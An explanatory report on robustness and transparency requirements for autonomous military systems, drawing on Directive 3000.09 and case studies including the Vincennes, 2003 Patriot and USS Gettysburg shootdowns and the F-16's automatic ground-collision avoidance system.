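# Robustness and transparency requirements for autonomous military systems used by personnel

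## What do "robust" and "transparent" mean for a military system with human users?

Autonomous military systems are machines and software that, once switched on, carry out part of a military task, such as finding a target, steering a vehicle or firing a weapon, with little or no human input. Soldiers, sailors and aircrew rely on them for protection, work beside them and answer for the results. How safely they can do so depends heavily on how robust and transparent the systems are. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when conditions vary, including in ways its designers did not anticipate. Transparency is the extent to which a system shows users its state, its goals, the basis for its actions and its likely errors in a form they can use. Both are harder to achieve on a battlefield than in a factory or an office, because an enemy is trying to make the system fail and the user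 may have only seconds to notice.

### The range of systems

Air-defence weapons have fired automatically for decades. Examples in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) include the Phalanx gun that protects ships from missiles, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot missile batteries. Under defined conditions, each can select and engage a target without a person firing that shot. Militaries accept this because attacks can arrive faster than a person can respond. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that defend bases and vehicles with such systems. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also covers robotic sentries, guided munitions, systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle, and loitering weapons, which circle an area until they find a target, in its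 survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017).

Drones are now the most numerous of these systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that they carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the Ukraine war. Most still need a continuous radio link to a pilot, and a single small attack drone can occupy three to six people. Onboard navigation aids and target recognition are already routine in the war, and they keep a drone useful after jamming cuts the link. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the drones could nonetheless correct their flight paths after losing the signal, and their onboard computer vision could identify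 and prioritise targets.

Uncrewed ground vehicles and boats carry supplies, lay and clear mines and evacuate the wounded. The US Army has studied convoys in which soldiers drive the lead truck and driverless trucks follow. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of how soldiers come to trust machines, cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that such a convoy would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk.

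Some of the most consequential military systems are purely software. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the act to a person. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which it made a formal programme in March 2026, does this for intelligence and targeting staffs. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include targeting software, since such software increasingly shapes the decision to strike. The argument is strong where software can both choose a target and order the shot. Where a person still makes the choice, the term "decision-support system" fits, though it doesn't indicate how carefully that person reviewed the options.

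### Who selects the target

American policy classifies weapons by the human role in choosing targets, with little regard to how sophisticated the machine is. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets this policy and defines three categories of weapon. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September.

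An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Just Security points out that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted and destroyed enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed so that its operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx is the usual example. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, Watts describes an automatic mode in which the gun detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. Phalanx still belongs in this category as long as someone on board can halt it.

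A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may automate the other steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has picked. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the idea to weapons of the 1940s such as the Bat, a radar-guided glide bomb that the US Navy used against ships in 1945. Soldiers and officials often call the three arrangements human "out of", "on" and "in" the loop.

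The categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a given model. In a Just Security example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered. The directive does not settle whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it hunted them one by one.

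The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on its orders. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on" the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final call on each target, which would make it semi-autonomous in use. Sources can even disagree about what a weapon is able to do. Just Security relays reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, choose and strike a target without an operator, while CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy and that the V2U comes closest. But whoever switches on a weapon has to know which mode it is in and which choices it will make alone.

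### Reliable is not the same as robust

The clearest official definitions are recent. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required that all AI in American national security work be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined each word:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
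- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary.

A remotely piloted drone can be reliable without being robust. Suppose it completes every flight on a range where the radio link works. Then an enemy jams the link, or a hill blocks it, and the drone falls out of the sky or drifts away, as CSIS reports most current models do. Nothing in the drone has broken, and its reliability figure was correct for the conditions on the range. A soldier can therefore make little use of a reliability figure without knowing the conditions in which it was measured.

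The definition of robustness does not specify the level of performance that a system must maintain. For a weapon, the right response to strange conditions may be to do less. A munition that breaks off its attack because it can no longer determine its position has failed the unit that fired it, but it has not caused an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The Department of Defense's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon that never fires would not meet that definition. The glossary lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as causes of failure, along with jamming and decoys. An operator's misreading of a confusing screen therefore counts as a failure of the system.

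Systems that learn from data are characteristically vulnerable to distribution shift and adversarial attacks. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Konaev and colleagues give a civilian example, the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software recognised pedestrians with high accuracy in simulations, but did much worse with people who behaved unexpectedly, by crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing or walking beside a bicycle. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to inputs, data or signals meant to make a system err. In one well-known demonstration, changes to an image too small for the eye to see led an algorithm to classify a turtle as a gun. Military systems face accidental distribution shift, as cars do on the road, and also adversaries looking for ways to deceive them.

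Test and evaluation, the trials and analysis a military uses to decide whether a system is fit for use, is meant to find such weaknesses beforehand.

### Who needs to see what, and when

The memorandum does not define transparency. The closest term it defines is controllability, since people must see that a system has gone wrong before they can correct it. The Department of Defense asks that the technology and data behind a weapon be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". These three qualities serve different people, and transparency is the broadest. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable reason for a particular output, such as why the software marked a truck as a missile launcher. Auditability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what the system did and what data it used.

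"Relevant personnel" includes people with very different amounts of time. The table lists their needs, building on the directive's provisions for operators, commanders and testers and on Konaev and colleagues' account of auditability.

| User | Time available | What the user needs to know | What mainly supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds, during use | Which mode the system is in, what it will do next, which steps are the operator's, how to stop it, and when it is likely to be wrong | A transparent display |
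| Commander who orders its use | Hours or days, before use | Where and against what it works, how an enemy could defeat it, how long and how far it will act once released | Transparency about limits, through test results and training |
| Maintainer and tester | Weeks, between uses | What has changed in the software, the data or the surroundings, why particular errors occurred, whether safety features still work | Explainability and auditability |
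| Investigator | Weeks or months, after an incident | What the system did, on which data and software version, and what the operator saw | Auditability |

A system can serve one kind of user well and fail another. Complete logs help an investigator but not a gunner facing an incoming missile. Konaev and colleagues warn that the interfaces with the most detail about a system's inner workings are not necessarily the easiest to use or the best for performance. In their example, a soldier driving in a convoy of partly driverless trucks needs to be told in ordinary words what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. An explanation of how the network weighs pixels is more useful to engineers.

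Explanations matter more when a person has minutes to think, as a targeting analyst may. Even then, the reason for an output can matter less than the quality of the data behind it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran because it was labeled a military facility, reportedly in out-of-date data. The article does not establish that software proposed the target. If a program had proposed it and given the label as the reason, that explanation would have been accurate but would not have helped anyone. The date of the entry would have given an analyst something to question.

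### Trust that fits the case

How users act on this information depends on how much they already trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, when people follow a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study that tested 25 pilots for both errors. When the researchers triggered an automated engine-fire warning while every other engine reading stayed normal, all 25 pilots shut the engine down. When the automation failed without an alert, for example by loading a wrong altitude, the pilots missed the failure 55 percent of the time, and more experienced pilots were less likely to catch it.

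Twenty-five pilots in a simulator are a small sample, and the equipment followed fixed rules, unlike software that learns. People might trust a more sophisticated machine more, or be wary of one they cannot understand. Still, the result weakens the assumption that experience with a system protects people from relying on it too much.

Users can also trust a system too little. Those who see it make an early mistake often underrate it, and then ignore it when it is right. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the system to the degree that it is dependable in the case at hand.

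The last few words of that definition matter most, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a program labels 1,000 vehicles as friendly or hostile. It mislabels 2 percent of the 900 vehicles in the open and 40 percent of the 100 under camouflage netting. That makes 18 errors in the open and 40 under the nets, so its overall accuracy is about 94 percent. An operator who relies on that average will trust the program slightly too little in the open and far too much under the nets.

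### Why each property needs the other

Suppose the operator has time to examine only 100 of those vehicles, and that a careful look always reveals an error. Without any warning about where the program is weak, the operator picks 100 at random and finds about 6 of the 58 errors, which leaves 52. If the program flags netting as a condition it handles badly, the operator checks the netted vehicles, finds 40 errors and leaves 18. The program is as fragile as before, but about two thirds fewer errors reach the next stage because the warning led the operator to check the vehicles where most of the errors were.

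If the program wrongly shows high confidence under the nets and low confidence in the open, the operator spends all 100 checks in the open and finds 2 errors. That leaves 56 errors, which is worse than having no indicator. The indicator therefore has to stay accurate in the same bad conditions that degrade the rest of the system.

Supervision also depends on failures being visible, because the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to recognize a failure in time to stop it. In friendly fire incidents in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down American and allied aircraft. In one case, the system had classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile, and the crew saw a false alarm that looked like a real one.

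In some situations, no display can help. When a missile is seconds away, a warning may arrive too late for anyone to act on it, so people must rely mostly on the weapon's own robustness. With a drone that guides itself after losing its link, jamming that cuts the pilot's control will usually cut the pilot's view as well. The pilot then can't see what the drone is doing just as it starts to make more of its own choices, so the commander has to understand before launch how it will behave.

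## What happened when crews could not tell that a system was wrong?

Air-defence crews have supervised automated weapons in combat for decades, and official inquiries have examined their worst mistakes in detail. American crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British jet and an American one in 2003, and another American jet in 2024. Each crew misidentified the aircraft it fired at, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one accident would not necessarily have prevented the next.

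### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system soon detected the flight. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later examined the system's recordings, which show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

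The sailors in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship fights, took the contact for an Iranian F-14 fighter after one operator reported a reply on a code that military aircraft use. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to the range of the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft while the airliner flew on. Other sailors then called out that the contact was descending towards the ship.

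The centre's large screens showed the contact's position but not its altitude. Sailors read the altitude as a number on a small display at their own consoles, and had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or diving. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The captain authorised two missiles, which hit the airliner about seven minutes after take-off and killed all 290 people on board.

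Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the errors to stress, fixation on the task and the crew's unconsciously distorting data to fit the attack they expected. By that account there was no failure of robustness, since the sensors and software produced correct data throughout. But the Navy's reviewers also recommended changes to the displays, including showing altitude on the large screens, which makes sense only if the design contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon would now count such a misreading as a failure of the system.

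Auditability was the system's strong point. Several crew members sincerely remembered a descending aircraft, and without the recordings investigators would have had little evidence to contradict them. Even so, *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a later paper on the shootdown, found enough discrepancies among the reports, hearings and studies to recommend changes in how investigators reconstruct such events.

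### Patriot, 2003

In Iraq, the software itself made the wrong identification. A Patriot battery has missile launchers, a radar and a control station, where a small crew supervises software that tracks and classifies what the radar detects. During the 2003 invasion, the batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

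On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British inquiry's public summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the criteria that Patriot's software used to identify anti-radiation missiles. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated such a missile coming directly at them. They checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded signal to an aircraft and waits for a device on board to reply, but they received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

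The crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but the software's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. This was a plain failure of robustness. No enemy deception was involved, and a friendly jet coming in to land is one of the most ordinary events in an air war.

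If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had little reason to expect that. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. A missile icon does not show that the missile category is wide enough to include a landing jet, which was what this crew most needed to know.

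When the crew interrogated the track and got no IFF reply, they were largely counting the same evidence twice, because the software already treated the absence of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and learned that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF mode before the engines started, and it passed. The navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any interrogation during the mission. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could see no sign of the failure and so did not know to follow them. Afterwards the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a live check with a control authority after each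 take-off.

Other safeguards failed for organisational reasons. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. The board named all of these as contributory factors and did not rank them.

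Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed the US Navy F/A-18 that the software had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a battalion officer responded to the apparent threat by ordering a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so that order was enough to launch the missiles. If Scharre's account is right, the people involved needed to know the weapon's mode at least as much as they needed a better radar picture.

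The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection, destroying eight and probably the ninth, and the battalions "operated reliably". Equipment that was reliable against ballistic missiles could still lack robustness when many friendly aircraft were flying.

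One reason the Board gave was that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The members were puzzled that nobody had ever won enough support to fix it. They also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". And they thought Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack much better than the war the crews were in. The summary adds that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. In the Vincennes case, by contrast, investigators could establish from recordings what the aircraft had done.

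According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training had focused Patriot officers on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, argues in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation changes an operator's job from controlling a weapon to supervising one. People are poor at supervising when little happens for hours and then everything happens at once, and the job takes more expertise than their training usually gives them.

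The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support this. The supporting changes matter as much as the added control. In the Tornado case, a person did decide to fire, so more authority would have helped that crew only if they had also had information that the software lacked or a reason to doubt its classification.

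### Why most alarms can be false

One such reason was that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and there were nine hostile missiles, a ratio the Board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. When threats are this rare, even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms.

Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. A system tracks 40,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile missiles. It detects all 10 missiles and misclassifies only one friendly track in 1,000, so it is right about 99.9 percent of the friendly aircraft. One in 1,000 of 40,000 is 40, which means that the crew receives 40 false alarms and 10 true ones:

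Share of alarms that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20 percent.

A crew that fired at every alarm would shoot at four friendly aircraft for each missile. The next table varies the traffic and the error rate. The numbers are still invented, and the system still detects every missile.

| Situation | Friendly tracks | Hostile missiles | Friendly tracks misclassified | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
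|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile attack, few friendly aircraft | 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 99% |
| Few missiles, crowded sky | 40,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 20% |
| Same sky, error rate four times lower | 40,000 | 10 | 1 in 4,000 | 10 | 50% |
| Same sky, error rate forty times lower | 40,000 | 10 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 | 91% |

The first two rows describe identical software. Under heavy attack, a crew that has learned to trust the system will almost always be right to fire. In the crowded sky the same habit is disastrous, though the icon on the screen looks the same. An alarm is more likely to be false than true whenever the misclassification rate exceeds the ratio of hostile to friendly tracks, which in the crowded sky is 1 in 4,000. A crew therefore needs to know the traffic as well as the system's accuracy, but a battery cut off from the wider air picture has trouble finding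 out what traffic is around it.

The example does not estimate Patriot's real error rate. About 60 batteries were deployed, and several could observe the same aircraft on one flight, so the Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With that many observations, even a very rare error was likely to occur at least once. Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of those 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly.

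A crew should not necessarily ignore an alarm that is probably false. The coalition feared chemical warheads, and one missile that got through might have killed far more people than a jet carries. A crew in this position needs more evidence quickly. If a second check correctly cleared 95 percent of friendly aircraft and never cleared a missile, the 40 false alarms would fall to 2, and 10 of the remaining 12 alarms, or 83 percent, would be real.

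That improvement depends on the second check failing independently of the first. If the software raised its 40 false alarms because those aircraft had broken transponders, querying the same transponders again would not clear any of the alarms. The share of real alarms would stay at 20 percent, but the crew would be more confident in them. A roughly similar failure led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

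### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Twenty-one years later, faulty IFF again helped an American crew mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships with missiles and drones. On the night of 21 to 22 December the carrier's jets struck targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the ship's crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the jets to hunt incoming drones and missiles.

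Several of the cruiser's sources of information about nearby aircraft were degraded. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length, describes intermittent faults in identification friend or foe (IFF) over the preceding weeks. The display sometimes showed stale IFF information or failed to match IFF replies with tracks from the network through which ships and aircraft share sensor data. Link 16, the data link friendly units use to exchange positions, had also degraded. It went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). As the jets returned, the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed on the cruiser, and full coverage did not resume until shortly before the engagement. The early-warning aircraft overhead was also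 having radar problems.

The two returning F/A-18s appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", which was accurate because the ship's systems had not identified them. But the watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that belief tends to make people read an unknown contact as an enemy.

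The crew also did not know that the IFF was faulty. A new shift had just taken over, and nobody had told the incoming operators about the malfunction (The Washington Times, 2025). To them, the lack of a friendly reply looked like evidence about the aircraft, when it was evidence about their own equipment. A display that distinguished "no reply from this aircraft" from "IFF not working properly" would have addressed that confusion, as would a proper handover between shifts.

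Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

By then people elsewhere in the strike group had signs that something was wrong. Air Force Times reports that a legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Supervised systems rely on people having the power to stop a weapon, but that power was of little use while nobody who had it understood what was happening.

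The investigators placed most of the blame on people. They found that the cruiser's commanding officer had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their conclusion that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

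Those findings distinguish Gettysburg from the Tornado case, in which an isolated battery had little other information. On the cruiser, several pieces of data indicated that the jets were friendly. But Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That over-reliance is hard to separate from how the technology presents its faults, because a crew can discount a broken sensor only if it knows the sensor is broken.

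The organisational failures began well before that night. Crews learn where a system is weak partly by practising together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Its crew took no part in planning the strikes, and members of the watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. An official in the strike group told investigators that two days gave them no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

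Accounts of the accident differ on how much equipment contributed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official press release, cites a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up to correct one another). It mentions no technical fault. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but also lists the malfunctioning IFF among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown.

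The Navy's response suggests that the equipment mattered a good deal. A Navy officer told reporters, including The War Zone's, that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the surface fleet. More than 30 Navy warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, alongside 15 training initiatives. Retraining the crew without repairing the software would have left sailors on other ships with the same unreliable information.

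The IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks, and crew members knew it, but reports of the failures did not travel properly up the chain of command. In his endorsement of the investigation, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had accumulated in the strike group. A commander deciding whether to rely on an automated defence needs to know the current condition of its parts as well as how it performed in testing.

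Friendly fire is still a problem. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and US Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That statement leaves open whether a machine or a person misidentified the jet.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

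The F-16 also has an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, which is one of the best examples of automation that military users have come to trust. It takes control from the pilot for a few seconds to stop the jet from flying into the ground. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014.

The system continually predicts the aircraft's path in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has left no margin, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then hands back control. Its engineers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Although the system exists to avoid collisions, ranking that rule last makes sense because pilots would turn the system off if it interfered with low flying or combat manoeuvres.

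The system acts late because of the second rule. It waits until a conscious pilot who meant to avoid the ground would already have pulled up, so an activation nearly always means that something has gone wrong. This timing addresses the problem that rare threats caused for Patriot. An F-16 is almost never in danger of hitting the ground, and a system that acted earlier would produce false alarms on many low-level flights.

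Pilots can see how close the system is to acting. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as the margin shrinks and meet as the recovery begins. In ordinary flying, pilots can therefore learn where the system would act without triggering it, and they can override it. The display cannot help a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn, one of the situations in which the system has saved lives.

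By the early 2020s, Auto GCAS had been credited with saving more than ten pilots. The evidence for these saves is strong because investigators can reconstruct the flight path and assess whether the jet would have hit the ground. Patriot has also had real successes, and the comparison favours Auto GCAS partly because its task is much easier. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and no enemy disguises it. A needless pull-up may take control from the pilot for a few seconds, whereas a needless Patriot launch can kill an aircrew.

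Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory have studied F-16 pilots' views of the system. In interviews during its early service, pilots generally trusted it because of its reliability, their understanding of how it worked, its interface and its reputation among other pilots. Stories of colleagues it had saved also influenced their trust. These studies measured what pilots said about the system, which is weaker evidence than a record of how they flew with it.

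A 2017 comparison by the same group found that novice pilots reported about as much trust in Auto GCAS as experienced pilots did, but scored higher on a measure of their potential for complacency. The experienced pilots had learned to fly the F-16 before it had a system that would pull it up automatically. As they retire, a growing share of squadron pilots will never have flown the jet without that protection.

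## What do official rules require?

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, nine years after the Patriot accidents, and rewrote it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the rewrite, called the original "in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapon systems" (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*) and the new version "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the weapons' dangers, agreed that the changes were not radical. Some of the smaller edits still matter a good deal to the people who use the weapons.

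The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". It bans no particular weapon and does not require a human "in the loop", though even senior officers have thought it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point, and comments that he was "simply wrong". The directive is more specific about how a weapon must perform, what its users must be able to see, and who must approve it.

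### How the weapon has to perform

The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires testing, training and doctrine together to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 text mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures. The longer phrase requires testers to include jamming, decoys and any other countermeasures an enemy could plausibly field, but not every one imaginable. "Adaptive" may be the most demanding word in the clause, because an enemy that has faced a drone for a month will probably have changed its camouflage and jamming, and a trial against its earlier methods is then only partial evidence that the drone will work.

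In 2012 the department wrote that these measures "will ensure" the required performance. The phrase "sufficient confidence" is more accurate, because no set of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to break it. It is also a looser standard, since someone has to decide how much confidence is enough.

The next clause requires a weapon to complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version had the time limit but not the area limit. Suppose a commander releases a loitering weapon over a valley for 30 minutes, and after ten minutes a target drives out of the valley. The old wording did not expressly stop the weapon from following, but the new wording does unless the operator agrees.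 If the enemy has jammed the link, the weapon cannot get that agreement and has to break off. The area limit depends on the weapon having an accurate record of its own position. If an enemy falsifies the satellite navigation signals, the weapon can leave the area without detecting that it has.

The 2023 revision dropped a sentence about lost communications. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, after losing communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Dropping this sentence probably has little practical effect, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails is an autonomous weapon by definition, and both versions require senior officials to approve such a weapon. But the old sentence stated plainly what an armed drone had to do when it lost its link,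 which the war in Ukraine has since made routine. Designers and operators now have to work this out from the definitions.

A separate clause requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The 2012 wording covered only failures that could lead to unintended engagements or let unauthorised parties take control. Because the department added "consequences", designing a weapon to fail harmlessly now counts towards meeting the requirement. For example, a munition could steer to empty ground when its seeker stops working. A new note in the glossary says that a weapon that never fires would not satisfy the rule.

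The directive's 2012 text did not mention artificial intelligence. Since 2023 the armed services have had to build AI-enabled weapons with "robust AI", so that the weapons are resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing (false signals meant to deceive a sensor). The directive refers readers to a separate Pentagon strategy for the definition of "robust AI". Before fielding, tests must also show that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. The two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 were eleven days apart, which gives some idea of how fast that may have to be.

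### What users must be able to see

The requirement for technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" does not appear in the 2012 version of the directive. The Department of Defense ties it to "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a weapon that could sink a ship should need to be more transparent, auditable and explainable than one that can only jam a radio. "Explainable by" means that personnel can explain the technology, perhaps from documents and test records. The clause does not oblige a manufacturer to put explanatory software on an operator's console. Because the directive does not list who the relevant personnel are, an engineer's understanding of the seeker might be enough to satisfy the clause even if the soldier firing the weapon does not understand it.

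Separate clauses on the interface protect that soldier better. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and the 2023 text adds the example of clearly indicating which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. That example fits what reportedly went wrong in the second Patriot shootdown, when people overlooked the battery's automatic mode. A console that plainly showed the next launch as the system's own action would have met the clause. The standard assumes a trained operator, so a display can comply even if untrained people can't understand it.

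The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status". The 2012 version required "traceable" feedback instead. The directive defines neither term, but in ordinary use, feedback is traceable if a person can follow it back to its source, perhaps afterwards, and transparent if it is clear to the person reading it now. How much this requirement helps depends on what counts as the system. When the crew of USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet one night, the weakness was in identification equipment and a data link that fed the ship's picture of the sky. The cruiser's displays could have complied that night if "system status" covers only the weapon, but they did not if it includes the equipment that the weapon's crew relies on to identify targets. The text supports either reading, and the second would be much more useful to a crew.

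Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions, but this doesn't require that they be able to recall a weapon in flight. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and wrote them into the directive in 2023. The "governable" principle goes further than the procedural requirement, calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. To satisfy it, a drone beyond radio contact would have to detect such behaviour and stop on its own.

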